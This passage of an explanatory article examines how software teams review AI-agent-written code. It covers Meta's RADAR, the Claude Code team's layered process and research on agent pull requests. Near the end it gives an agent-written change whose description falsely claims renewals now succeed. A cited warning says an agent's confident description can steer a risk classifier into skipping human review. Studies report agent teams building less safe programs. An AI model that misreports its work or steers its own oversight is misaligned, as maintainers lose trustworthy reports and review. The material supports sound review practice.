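| Only reviewer bots | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

When both people and bots had commented, the projects merged between 61 and 68 percent of pull requests. Chowdhury and Ferdous also examined the 98 closed pull requests that only bots had commented on. In 59 of them, 30 percent or less of the comments raised a significant problem such as a crash, a security hole or a design flaw. They conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment and that reviewer agents should not replace people.

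The study doesn't establish the cause, though the advice may still be sound. Bots comment automatically, while people comment on changes that interest them, so a pull request with only bot comments may be one that no maintainer wanted. The bots-only group was also twice as likely to be still open, which neglect would explain at least as well as bad reviewing. Chowdhury and Ferdous did not measure the noise in merged pull requests, so we don't know whether it was lower there. They classified comments partly by keywords, which can miss useful remarks, and they acknowledge that correlation doesn't prove causation. The study also grouped different kinds of bots together, including GitHub's security scanner, which commented on 36 of the 98 pull requests. All the data predates 2026, so it is weak evidence about current reviewer agents.

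The Linux kernel has a more direct measurement of how many bugs a reviewer agent finds. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced a system that uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list. In a statement quoted in *Sashiko* (Speed, 2026), Gushchin says the system found 53 percent of an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent bugs. Gushchin identified the bugs by the "Fixes:" tags that developers add when they repair an earlier commit. The kernel's human reviewers had therefore missed all of these bugs, which makes 53 percent more impressive than it sounds.

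False alarms are harder to count. Speed reports the developers' estimate that they are "well within 20 percent". Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, cited a hit rate of about 60 percent on actual bugs. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this figure counts reviews, not comments. For example, if ten reviews contain four comments each, and six of the reviews include exactly one correct comment, the hit rate is 60 percent but only 6 of the 40 comments are right.

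The effect of a wrong review comment depends on what developers do with it. In *Everyone insane or what?*, kernel developer pbonzini (2026) wrote that most colleagues found the false positive rate acceptable and that human reviewers have false positives too, but "we just call them questions". Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of pbonzini's patch series. Another reader of the same news site, iabervon (2026), pointed out in *False positive identification rate* that a developer may introduce a new bug trying to satisfy a mistaken comment. An agent told to resolve every comment seems more likely to do this than an experienced kernel developer, so it should be allowed to reject a comment and explain why.

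### Copies of one model

If a reviewer agent runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, both may overlook the same faults. Suppose a model can't recognise 20 of 100 faults at all and has a 70 percent chance of catching each of the others. One review catches 56 on average and three reviews together catch about 78, but no number of reviews will catch more than 80. Voting doesn't help with the remaining 20, and it can discard a correct finding if the voters all misunderstand it.

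In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who writes as paddo (2026) raises this objection to Anthropic's process, in which every reviewer appears to be Claude. In paddo's benchmark, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

In everyday work, paddo has Codex, Grok or Gemini review changes after Claude reviews them. The logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026 contain 51 of these second reviews. Of these, 45 found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and 29 found a serious one. The bugs included a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out, and a file path that let one user read another's files.

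Paddo calls these numbers "a signal, not a benchmark" for several reasons. Claude ran only at its medium effort setting. Some changes gained new commits after Claude had read them, so it could not have caught a few of the bugs. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious results, and the 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes. A small model extracted the counts, and paddo only spot-checked them.

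The logs also don't include a second Claude review of the same changes as a control. That review would probably have found some of these bugs too, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much from reviewing the changes again. Claude also judged which findings were real, so it may have rejected correct findings about the kinds of bugs it tends to miss.

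Even so, a second model is cheap enough to be worth trying on risky changes. In paddo's logs, about a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, so an agent should check each one against the code before acting on it. Different models can also miss the same problems. On one change in paddo's benchmark, no model from any company passed.

### Review loops that never end

When one agent reviews a change and another fixes it, each fix gives the reviewer something new to read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

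Loops can also continue because the reviewer keeps reporting problems in old code. InfoQ mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change, and a reviewer can keep finding such problems indefinitely in a large codebase. These findings can be valuable. Anthropic's reviewer found an old bug, next to a customer's change, that was silently wiping a store of encryption keys. But a serious bug in old code should get its own issue and fix, and it needn't keep an unrelated pull request open.

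Reviewers can also disagree about the remedy. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes an experiment in which reviewer agents saw the same problem but had not agreed on a fix after three rounds and about half an hour. The company, which sells security software, recommends treating such disagreement as a signal to stop. The agents may be facing a design choice that the team has never made.

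Fixes can introduce new faults. In an example from Imbue (2026), a reviewer agent found a memory leak, a typo and some unused code in a change to Ansible, a tool for managing servers. A Claude Sonnet agent that received short summaries of the comments fixed all three. When it received the full comments, with more than 6,000 characters of reasoning, it devised its own approach, which was wrong. This is a single case, but it suggests giving the fixing agent a brief description of each problem and rerunning every test after each round of fixes.

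*Autonomous PR Review Loop*, a published setup for GitHub, limits the loop to three rounds by default, then escalates to a person. It requests at most one fix per commit, however many bots have commented, and ignores the fixing agent's own comments so that they can't restart the loop. The person should receive the list of unresolved findings, since a problem that three attempts failed to fix is probably the best place to start reading.

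### Scoring a reviewer agent

A team that changes its reviewer's model or instructions needs to know whether the reviewer has improved. According to paddo, Anthropic turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer only if the score rises.

The library already has one test case. Its team could give the reviewer the first fix, with the code as it stood that day, and check whether the reviewer mentions the reminders. Because the answer varies between runs, they might run the test ten times and record how often the reviewer mentions them. They must hide the later history, including the complaint and the revert, or the reviewer may find the answer there. They should also include harmless changes and count the false alarms, since a reviewer that objects to every change would catch every past incident.

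Users' ratings are easier to collect but incomplete. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to its reviewer's comments and uses the counts to tune the reviewer. The ratings can show which comments are unhelpful, but they don't cover problems the reviewer missed.

### Making one agent responsible for the whole

Adding reviewer agents can leave the most important check undone if each agent looks only at its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not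 do both, so the agents had to choose how much to favour safety over cost.

The teams chose less safe programs than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two other models. On a second job, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had earlier reported that teams behaved less ethically across 12 tasks.

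Srinivasan and colleagues tried several forms of review: a reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everything. None reliably closed the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A possible explanation from the transcripts is that agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis job, but the link was weaker on the recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group fail to help.

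The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to edit any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. It also worked on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained.

All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model annotated the transcripts. The teams were also building programs from scratch under conflicting goals, which differs considerably from reviewing a bug fix. But the same gap can occur in a review pipeline where one agent checks security, another checks style and a third reads the diff for bugs. At the library, each of them could have passed the first fix without running the nightly job. The team should have one agent run that job on realistic loans and read every email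 it sends. That agent should be able to block the change, whichever file the fault is in.

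## Deciding which changes need a person

Even if an agent can block bad changes, a team still has to decide whether a person must read the ones it doesn't block. The team can have a person read every change or only the risky ones, or it can have people set the rules and watch the results without reading code.

### The case for each policy

Predicting which changes are dangerous is hard, and nobody has to do it if a person reads every change. The library's first fix deleted one character, and many people sorting changes by risk would have put it among the safest. Reading everything also means that somebody always knows what went into the product. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of AI-authored pull requests. The respondents did not think passing tests and plausible explanations were enough on their own, and wanted stronger links between generated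 code, the people who verify it and the people who maintain it.

Familiar review practices may not be enough on their own. The library's reviewer read the one-character diff and still approved it. Requiring a person to review every change also stops working when changes arrive faster than people can read them, because reviewers start to skim and an approval no longer shows that anyone read the code closely. The policy suits projects that receive few changes or where almost any mistake would be serious.

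Reviewing only the risky changes lets people spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm. It saves less time than the number of exempted changes suggests, because safe changes are usually quick to review. Suppose a team gets 100 changes a week, and 60 are low-risk changes that take five minutes each to review, while the other 40 take half an hour each. Exempting the 60 saves only 5 of the 25 hours. The policy also depends on sorting the changes correctly.

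Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, argues for not reading code at all. Martin began with the rule "I will not read a line of this code" and built other protections around it. Martin writes the requirements, agents write the code and tests, and several different models review the result. Martin then uses the finished product as a customer would. For a service that reports live football scores, this means checking that the scores match the game, responses arrive within 200 milliseconds and no passwords leak into the logs. Martin argues that bugs matter less than they used to because agents can fix them quickly.

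This approach could have caught the library's late reminders, because anyone trying out the nightly job would have seen them. But Martin admits that it isn't safe to stop reading code, that the method allows some extra downtime, and that teams lose the knowledge they used to gain from review. Quick fixes also help only with reversible damage. If a fault publishes borrowers' addresses, correcting the code an hour later doesn't make them private again.

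The best policy depends on who relies on the software. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a solo developer with no users has a different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. Most teams are somewhere between the two, and only some of their changes need human review.

### How Meta's RADAR routes a change

Meta's automated review system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), exempts low-risk changes from human review. Adams and colleagues describe it as a sequence of stages, and a diff that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

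1. **Sort by author and source.** RADAR first separates diffs written by people from those written by bots. It then divides the bot diffs into three groups. A deterministic codemod is a program that makes a fully specified edit across many files without using a language model. An AI codemod has a model generate each edit. A RACER runbook is a prewritten prompt for one type of task, such as removing unused code, which Meta's RACER agent carries out.
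2. **Apply the eligibility gates.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under SOX (a US law on company accounts) and anything that requires additional reviews. Bots must come from a source that Meta has vetted. Human authors must have a suitable role and belong to an on-call rotation, the group that takes turns responding to failures. Their diffs can't be drafts or touch files on a blocklist.
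3. **Check the Diff Risk Score.** A machine-learning model predicts how likely the diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, meaning a failure in the live product. RADAR compares the score with a threshold.
4. **Run an AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each change into predefined categories. Safe ones include formatting, documentation, extra logging and new tests. A single risk signal, such as a logic error or a security hole, disqualifies the diff. The model must also report confidence of at least 8 out of 10, which is a setting on the model's own scale and doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of being right.
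5. **Make the final checks and land the diff.** The final checks follow fixed rules and don't rely on a model's judgement. A bot's diff then lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Human authors have more choice at the end. If a diff passes the first set of criteria, its author can land it immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also passes a stricter set, it needs no human review, though the author can still ask for one.

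| Source of the diff | How Meta vets the source | Usual risk threshold | AI reviews each diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | Approves the program once | None | No |
| AI codemod | Reviews its configuration | P20 | Yes |
| RACER runbook | Checks its record over 60 days | P20, or P50 for trusted runbooks | Yes |
| Person | Checks role, experience and on-call duty | P5 | Yes |

The thresholds are percentiles. P5 admits the 5 percent of diffs with the lowest risk scores, P20 the lowest 20 percent and P50 the lowest 50 percent. Percentiles are relative, so they set no fixed limit on risk. If agents began to write riskier code overall and Meta updated the ranking to match, P20 would still admit 20 percent of all diffs.

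Bots get a looser threshold than people, probably in part because a runbook does the same job repeatedly, so its past results are evidence about its next diff, whereas a person's next diff could be almost anything. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days, have low rates of reverts and human rejections, and have landed enough diffs for its record to be meaningful.

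Meta limits each runbook to between 10 and 2,000 diffs a day, depending on its record, which limits how many bad diffs it can land before anyone notices a problem. Meta permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that work in sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks whose names contain words such as "test", so that no runbook changes the testing system without human oversight.

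Each organisation within Meta can adjust the thresholds. One set its threshold for bots so loosely that the risk score no longer filtered their diffs, and relied on the AI review instead.

### Why the authorship label matters

RADAR's first step depends on how a change's authorship is labelled. If a Meta engineer has an agent write a change and submits it under their own name, the change takes the human route and has to meet the P5 threshold. The same code from a trusted runbook would have to meet only P50. Wrong labels can also make a runbook's revert rate look better than it is, if people land its failed attempts under their own names. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that people use AI in diffs that count as human-written, which blurs the categories.

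*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which also analyses responses from 239 practitioners, recommends deciding whether a change can proceed by its evidence, scope, ownership and risk, and by how responsive its author is, but not by whether an AI wrote it. This conflicts with RADAR less than it first appears to, because RADAR doesn't treat all bots alike. Two runbooks that make identical edits can get different treatment if one has a history of reverts. A label that only identifies a change as AI-written is therefore too broad for routing. It is much more useful to know that a particular runbook wrote the change and that people reverted none of its last 500, but that record is possible only if labels name the source.

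### What Meta reports

RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them (62 percent), reaching 25,000 reviews a day. Its revert rate was one third that of other diffs, and its production incident rate was one fiftieth.

Both rates are shares of the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. Some of those presumably landed after a person reviewed them, but others may never have landed, so nobody could have reverted them. In the extreme case where none of the 204,000 landed, the revert rate among landed diffs would be about 1.6 times as high. In that case, and if the comparison figure counts only landed diffs, RADAR's revert rate would be just over half that of other diffs instead of a third.

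Adams and colleagues also write that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100 percent. They compared the median time from publishing to closing for diffs that RADAR handled with the median for diffs that people reviewed, but they don't give either median. If the median for human-reviewed diffs was 330 percent longer, it was 4.3 times RADAR's, and the reduction was about 77 percent. If they meant that it was 3.3 times as long, the reduction was about 70 percent. They also report that the median time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35 percent lower.

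Meta relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31 percent. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not harm safety, but they report revert and incident rates only for all of RADAR's diffs combined. The most useful figure would be the revert rate for diffs between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which RADAR began to accept only after the change. Those diffs could have a much higher revert rate than the rest without raising the overall rate much.

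### Why low revert rates can mislead

RADAR accepts diffs that look unlikely to cause trouble, so they should have fewer reverts whoever approves them. This can distort a comparison between machine and human approval. In an invented example, a machine approves 10,000 changes, most of them low-risk, and people approve another 10,000, most of them high-risk.

| Approved by | Low-risk changes | Reverted | High-risk changes | Reverted | Reverted overall |
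|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 9,000 | 45 (0.5%) | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 95 (0.95%) |
| People | 2,000 | 8 (0.4%) | 8,000 | 320 (4%) | 328 (3.28%) |

The machine's overall revert rate is less than a third of the people's, much like RADAR's. But people have lower revert rates on both low-risk and high-risk changes. At those rates, the machine's 10,000 changes would have led to 76 reverts instead of 95. People have a higher overall rate only because they reviewed most of the high-risk changes. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

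No published work shows whether the same is true at Meta. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that RADAR's diffs were not randomly selected. They also argue that Meta loses little shared knowledge through automated review for now, because these diffs are "qualitatively different" from the ones people usually review. This difference is a good reason not to compare the two groups' revert rates directly.

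Sorting by risk could also explain much of the difference in incidents. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the Diff Risk Score flags 10 percent of diffs and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The flagged diffs would then cause incidents at more than 13 times the rate of the rest, even before RADAR reviewed anything. Faults in low-risk diffs may also take longer to find, since nobody reads these diffs and many touch code that few users would notice.

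Experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the footnote reporting this is loosely worded. This direct evidence supports RADAR's safety better than the one-fiftieth figure does, but people judging in hindsight can be wrong about what a reviewer would have noticed.

The best test would send a random half of the eligible diffs to people and leave the rest to RADAR. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 percent in the invented example, each half would need about 70,000 diffs. At 25,000 a day, Meta could collect that many in under a week, but people would have to read 70,000 diffs it considers safe. A small team could never run this test, so it has to base its rules mainly on how much damage a change could do.

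### The Claude Code team's process

Anthropic's Claude Code team has moved most of the reading to machines. Its aim, according to Wang, is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents. A change passes through these layers:

1. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the diff in a fresh context.
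2. Required CI runs on the pull request.
3. Reviewer agents look for bugs, and a separate review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either one block the merge.
4. A classifier, a model that sorts changes by risk, decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one or two.
5. A merge queue runs the checks again with the change applied to the latest main version.
6. The change goes out behind a flag, a switch that can turn a feature off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, and the team then releases it gradually.
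7. The author and the on-call engineer watch for problems. They can switch off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change.

Changes to some files always need review by a person, whatever the classifier's result. According to paddo, these include files for billing, the auto-updater and CI. These are sensible choices because a billing fault can take people's money, a broken updater may be unable to deliver the update that fixes it, and a change to CI can weaken the checks on every later change. The team also never counts an agent's approval as a person's.

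Quick rollback makes it reasonable to have fewer people review changes. If a fault reaches only Anthropic's employees and someone can switch it off in minutes, a review that would have caught it prevents relatively little harm. A team that releases to everyone at once and needs a day to undo a change can't expect the same results from the same approval rules.

The team tracks how many human approvals and comments pull requests receive, and how long they wait for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because saving time on review doesn't help if people then spend that time repairing bad code.

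### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40 percent. Quality didn't collapse as the volume grew, but the number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, September would have had 20 percent more reverts than June.

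The comparison also can't show that the review process caused the improvement, because the mix of changes may have shifted. Suppose that in June the team merged 500 routine changes and 500 complex ones, and reverted 1 percent of the routine changes and 9 percent of the complex ones. That makes 50 reverts, or 5 percent of all merges. In September it merged 500 complex changes again but 1,700 routine ones, and the revert rate for each kind stayed the same. It then had 62 reverts among 2,200 changes, or 2.8 percent. Merges more than doubled and the reverted share fell by 44 percent, although the team got no better at catching faults in either kind of change.

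The models that write the code may also have improved over the summer, and if the team changed several layers of its process, the total doesn't show which of them helped. Developers may have begun to deal with faults differently, for example by switching off a flag or quickly merging a correction, neither of which counts as a revert. Wang's post appeared on 15 October, so changes from June had about four months to cause trouble, while some from September had only a few weeks. Counting only the reverts within, say, 14 days of each merge would remove that difference.

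The team could learn more by introducing a new layer for a random half of its changes. If it can't, it could compare revert rates within each risk tier before and after adding the layer. This would at least account for a shift in the mix of changes, as long as the classifier had stayed the same.

### When a model may remove a reviewer

Other teams can now buy similar arrangements. Since September, Copilot's approval has been able to count towards the number a project requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that this is off by default and that administrators can limit it to certain file paths. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a more detailed system, now in public beta. Each project writes a policy file that sets how many people each part of the code needs. For example, billing code might need two people, and sample data for tests might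 need one once Claude's review has passed. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies.

The conditions in these rules can be facts, such as which files a change touches, or a model's answer to a question, such as how risky the change is. In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) argues that models should be able to add reviewers but never remove them. A model that wrongly flags a change as affecting logins wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas one that wrongly classifies a change as routine may let a bad change merge unread. Mawer also quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that text by a pull request's author "can steer a classifier's answer". If an agent writes both the code and the description, a confident phrase such as "simple refactoring, no change in behaviour" could reduce the review that the agent's work receives.

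Meta and the Claude Code team both let models decide that a change needs no human reviewer, which would be hard to avoid at their volume. The danger depends on which changes the fixed rules would let merge unread if the model answered "safe" every time. Under Mawer's rule, only changes the team had already decided to exempt would merge unread. Under RADAR, if the AI review approved everything, any diff from an eligible source could merge unread once it passed the gates and the risk threshold. In a system where the classifier alone sets the tier, every change outside the protected files would merge unread.

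Mawer's main complaint about Claude Approvals is that one of its suggested policies would let too much through. Once Claude's review passes, that policy requires only one person, and the author counts. Changes to software libraries, CI or the files that instruct agents could therefore merge when no person except their author has looked at them. Agent instruction files such as AGENTS.md are easy to overlook because they contain ordinary prose, but an instruction there to skip slow tests could affect every change agents make afterwards.

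### Tiers for a small team

A rough calculation can show when a review is worth a person's time:

```
expected hours saved = p × q × h
```

Here *p* is the chance that the change has a serious fault, *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *h* is the harm the fault would do if missed, in hours of work. Suppose *p* is 2 percent, *q* is 30 percent and a fault would take 20 hours to clean up. The review then saves 0.12 hours on average, or about seven minutes, so it is worth doing if it takes five minutes but not if it takes half an hour. If a fault would do harm equivalent to 500 hours of work, even a review of nearly three hours would be worthwhile. The calculation leaves out what the reviewer learns about the code, which is a reason to review somewhat more than the calculation alone would justify.

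A team will rarely know these numbers, but it can judge what affects them. The source's record is evidence about *p*, while *h* depends on how much damage the change could do and how easily it can be undone. The table below uses all three factors to sort changes into risk tiers. Each tier has one rule for how many people must approve a change. The person who gave the agent its task counts as the author, and their approval doesn't count towards the total. If the columns put a change in different tiers, the strictest one applies.

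| People besides the author | Possible damage | Reversibility | Source's record | Examples at the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing that borrowers use or that affects their data | A revert restores everything | People have read at least 30 of its changes of this kind, and the team has reverted none | Typing errors in the developers' notes, code formatting |
| One | Borrowers are inconvenienced for a while | A revert fixes it within a day and leaves nothing behind | New, or too few changes to judge | Layout of the search page, a new filter for the catalogue |
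| Two | Money, personal data, logins, or the checks on later changes | Some harm remains after a revert, such as a sent email or a deleted record | It caused an incident in the past 60 days | Fines, borrowers' emails, database changes, CI, agent instructions |

A small team should not put much weight on a good record. If a source has made *n* changes without a revert, its true revert rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 30 changes, that is 10 percent. Bringing that down to 1 percent takes about 300 changes. A busy runbook at Meta could land that many in a day, but a library's agent might not reach it in a year. A clean record is therefore only one of the conditions for the lowest tier, and the conditions in the other two columns keep the damage small if the record was luck. A new model or a rewritten set of instructions should count as a new source, because the old record may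 no longer apply.

The table leaves out the size of a change because a small change isn't necessarily safe. Ana Ruiz's fix only replaces one comparison with two, but it belongs in the strictest tier because nobody can recall a sent email and a late reminder can cost borrowers money. A team may still want to limit large changes because they are harder to read.

File paths can settle most cases without a model. The library could put the folders for fines, emails, logins and CI under the two-person rule, and require one person for everything else except a short list of exempt files. Path rules miss dangerous code in unexpected places. If the overdue comparison is in a general file of date functions, a rule for the email folder won't cover it. An agent can help by finding every part of the program that uses the changed lines and raising the change's tier if the nightly email job is one of them.

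Before the rules take effect, the library can apply them to its last hundred merged changes and look closely at those it later reverted. Claude Approvals has a similar "observe mode", which shows the results a policy would produce without enforcing them. The rules should require two people for the first overdue fix. If they require fewer, the team has left the file with the comparison off its list.

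## How people read agent-written changes

Under the library's new rules, two people besides the author would read the first overdue fix. That would help only if they looked further than the original reviewer did, because the diff did not show the damage to the reminders.

### A reading order

A reviewer can put five questions to a change:

1. **Is the change wanted?** Read the original complaint or request before the description, because an agent that misread the request will have described its own version of it. If the project wouldn't want even a perfect version of this change, stop.
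2. **Does the description match the diff?** For each thing the description promises, find the lines that do it. Then look for lines that no promise explains.
3. **What do the tests leave out?** Think of what a user would notice if the change were wrong, and check whether any test would fail.
4. **What else does it touch?** Search for every other part of the program that uses the changed code.
5. **Could the submitter explain it?** Ask about a choice or a failure that the description doesn't cover.

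The early questions are quick to answer and can end the review, so briefly checking the complaint first may save the reviewer a much longer read of the code.

Maintainers' reasons for refusing changes fit this order fairly well. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) examined 60 agent-written pull requests from public projects, half of them merged. Of the 30 unmerged pull requests, 10 involved a disagreement about design, 7 were incomplete, and only 2 failed mainly because of CI.

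The fourth question is the easiest to skip, because the page shows only the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) searched 92,042 review comments on agent-written pull requests for the names of existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent could have reused. Only 6.5 percent of the comments included such a name. Reviewers probably check outside code more often than that, because the search missed many references and reviewers can look without commenting. Comments on human-written changes showed a similar pattern.

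### A passing change to refuse

Suppose borrowers complain that they sometimes get an error page when they renew a book online. A volunteer submits this agent-written change:

```
 def renew(loan):
-    loan.due_date += LOAN_PERIOD
-    save(loan)
+    try:
+        loan.due_date += LOAN_PERIOD
+        save(loan)
+    except DatabaseError:
+        log("Renewal failed")
     return "You have renewed your book."
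```

+def test_renewal_when_database_is_busy():
+    with busy_database():
+        assert "error" not in renew(example_loan)
```

The description reads: "Fix failed renewals. Renewals now complete reliably when the database is busy. No other behaviour changes."

In the old code, a busy database stopped the program at `save`, and the borrower saw an error page. The new code catches the error, logs it and continues to the last line. The new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and all the older tests pass.

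The complaint is real and deserves a fix, but borrowers want their books renewed, and removing the error page helps them only if the renewal goes through. According to the description, it will, but no line in the diff fixes or retries a failed save. A borrower whose renewal fails now gets a message that it worked, keeps the book and runs up a fine. The reviewer could reject the change at this point.

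The remaining questions show the submitter what a better version needs. The test checks the wording of the message but never reads the due date back from the database. A search for `renew` finds a nightly job that renews loans for housebound borrowers and tries again an hour later if it gets an error. After this change, the job would never get an error, so it would not retry.

Finally, the reviewer could ask what a borrower should see when the save fails. A submitter who understood the code would probably spot the fault while answering. The refusal can be short:

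```
I can't accept this, because a borrower whose renewal fails now gets a
message that it worked. Please retry the save, and tell the borrower if
it still fails. The nightly job needs to receive the error too. I'll
reopen this if you add a test that reads the due date back from the
database.
```

A submitter can paste the reviewer's question into an agent and return its answer. Colleagues can avoid this by talking briefly, but maintainers have to judge strangers by what they write. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 82 percent of respondents said a newcomer's professional response to initial feedback strongly affected whether they found an AI-authored change credible, while 23 percent said the same of an active GitHub profile. The paper argues that responding well is hard without understanding the change, but this is becoming less true as agents get better at answering review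 comments.

### What happened in public projects

Much of the published evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted on GitHub. Nachuma and Zibran analysed 33,596 of them, from five agents, in projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks). The projects had merged 71.5 percent, closed 21.6 percent without merging and left 6.9 percent open. The merged share was 82.6 percent for Codex, 53.8 percent for Devin and 43.0 percent for Copilot.

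These figures describe earlier versions of the five agents, whose developers have since replaced the underlying models. Nachuma and Zibran downloaded the data in November 2025, but most of it is older. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) date the version they used to 10 August 2025, and another study of AIDev found reviews only from January to July of that year.

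A high merge rate doesn't mean that people read the code and liked it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked at the same number of pull requests from the same dataset and found no recorded review for 61.4 percent. If the two sets are identical, projects merged about 24,000 pull requests, but only about 13,000 of the whole set had a recorded review, so at least 11,000 (46 percent of those merged) had none. People read some of these without leaving a comment, which the study had no way to detect.

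Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with as many human-written ones and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often or less often. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison covers only changes that projects accepted, so it doesn't measure the quality of everything the agents submitted.

### Why the studies disagree

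According to Agarwal and colleagues, studies of agent-written pull requests contradict one another. They disagree about whether these pull requests are larger or smaller than human-written ones and about how much effort reviewers spend on them. Some find that projects accept them less often, while another finds that projects accept Claude's and Codex's more often. Many of these studies use the AIDev dataset, but they select different agents and projects and set different minimums for project popularity or activity.

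Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied only Python projects, excluded pull requests that were still open, and collected data up to 20 November 2025.

| Agent | Merged, according to Nachuma and Zibran | Merged, according to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 90.0% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 69.4% |
| All five agents | 71.5% | 77.4% |

The total merge rates in the two studies nearly agree. Without open pull requests, Nachuma and Zibran's total would have been 76.8 percent. But Copilot's merge rate is lower than Devin's in one study and far higher in the other. Leaving out open pull requests explains part of Copilot's rise, since it had an unusually large number of them. It can't explain Devin's fall, because removing undecided cases can only raise a merge rate. Devin's fall must come from differences in the Python projects or the later months.

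The mix of agents in a sample can also reverse a comparison with people. If projects merged 65 percent of human-written pull requests, agents would appear to do better than people in a sample with four Codex pull requests for every Copilot one. At the rates in the first column, that sample would have a merge rate of 75 percent. With the proportions swapped, the rate would be 51 percent, and agents would appear to do worse.

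Agents may also differ in when they open a pull request. A developer who checks an agent's work first and submits only what they want to keep will merge nearly all of it. If the agent opens the pull request before anyone has looked, its failures also count in the merge rate. This could be why projects decided half of Codex's pull requests in under an hour, while the median for Copilot was 13 hours. A team that wants to evaluate its own agent should therefore use its own records and count from when someone gives the agent a task.

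### What reviewers do

The amount of human review also depends on which projects a study includes. In Duma and colleagues' full sample, people visibly took part in reviewing 16 percent of agent-written pull requests. In the projects where the study also had data on human-written pull requests, the share was 30 percent, almost the same as the 31 percent for the human-written ones.

In those projects, 26 percent of human comments on agent-written pull requests gave instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2 percent on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues call this steering. People can steer an agent after reading the code carefully, but they can also tell it to fix a check without looking at the code, so a team that counts comments as evidence of oversight should leave these out. Many of the remaining comments only say "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

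*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that discussions people started about AI-generated code had 11.8 percent more comments than those they started about human-written code. The average for human-written code was 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five discussions. The study covered discussions attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects from 2022 to November 2025, and the figure for AI-generated code comes from 6,519 of the 278,790 discussions. Several later papers report the result as 11.8 percent more rounds of review, but the study counted comments within each discussion.

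Some of the extra comments were wasted. In one discussion, an agent offered to move part of its change into a separate pull request. When the reviewer later asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests. Zhong and colleagues identified authorship by the submitting account, so they counted code that an agent wrote and a developer submitted as human-written. This may hide some of the difference between agent-written and human-written changes.

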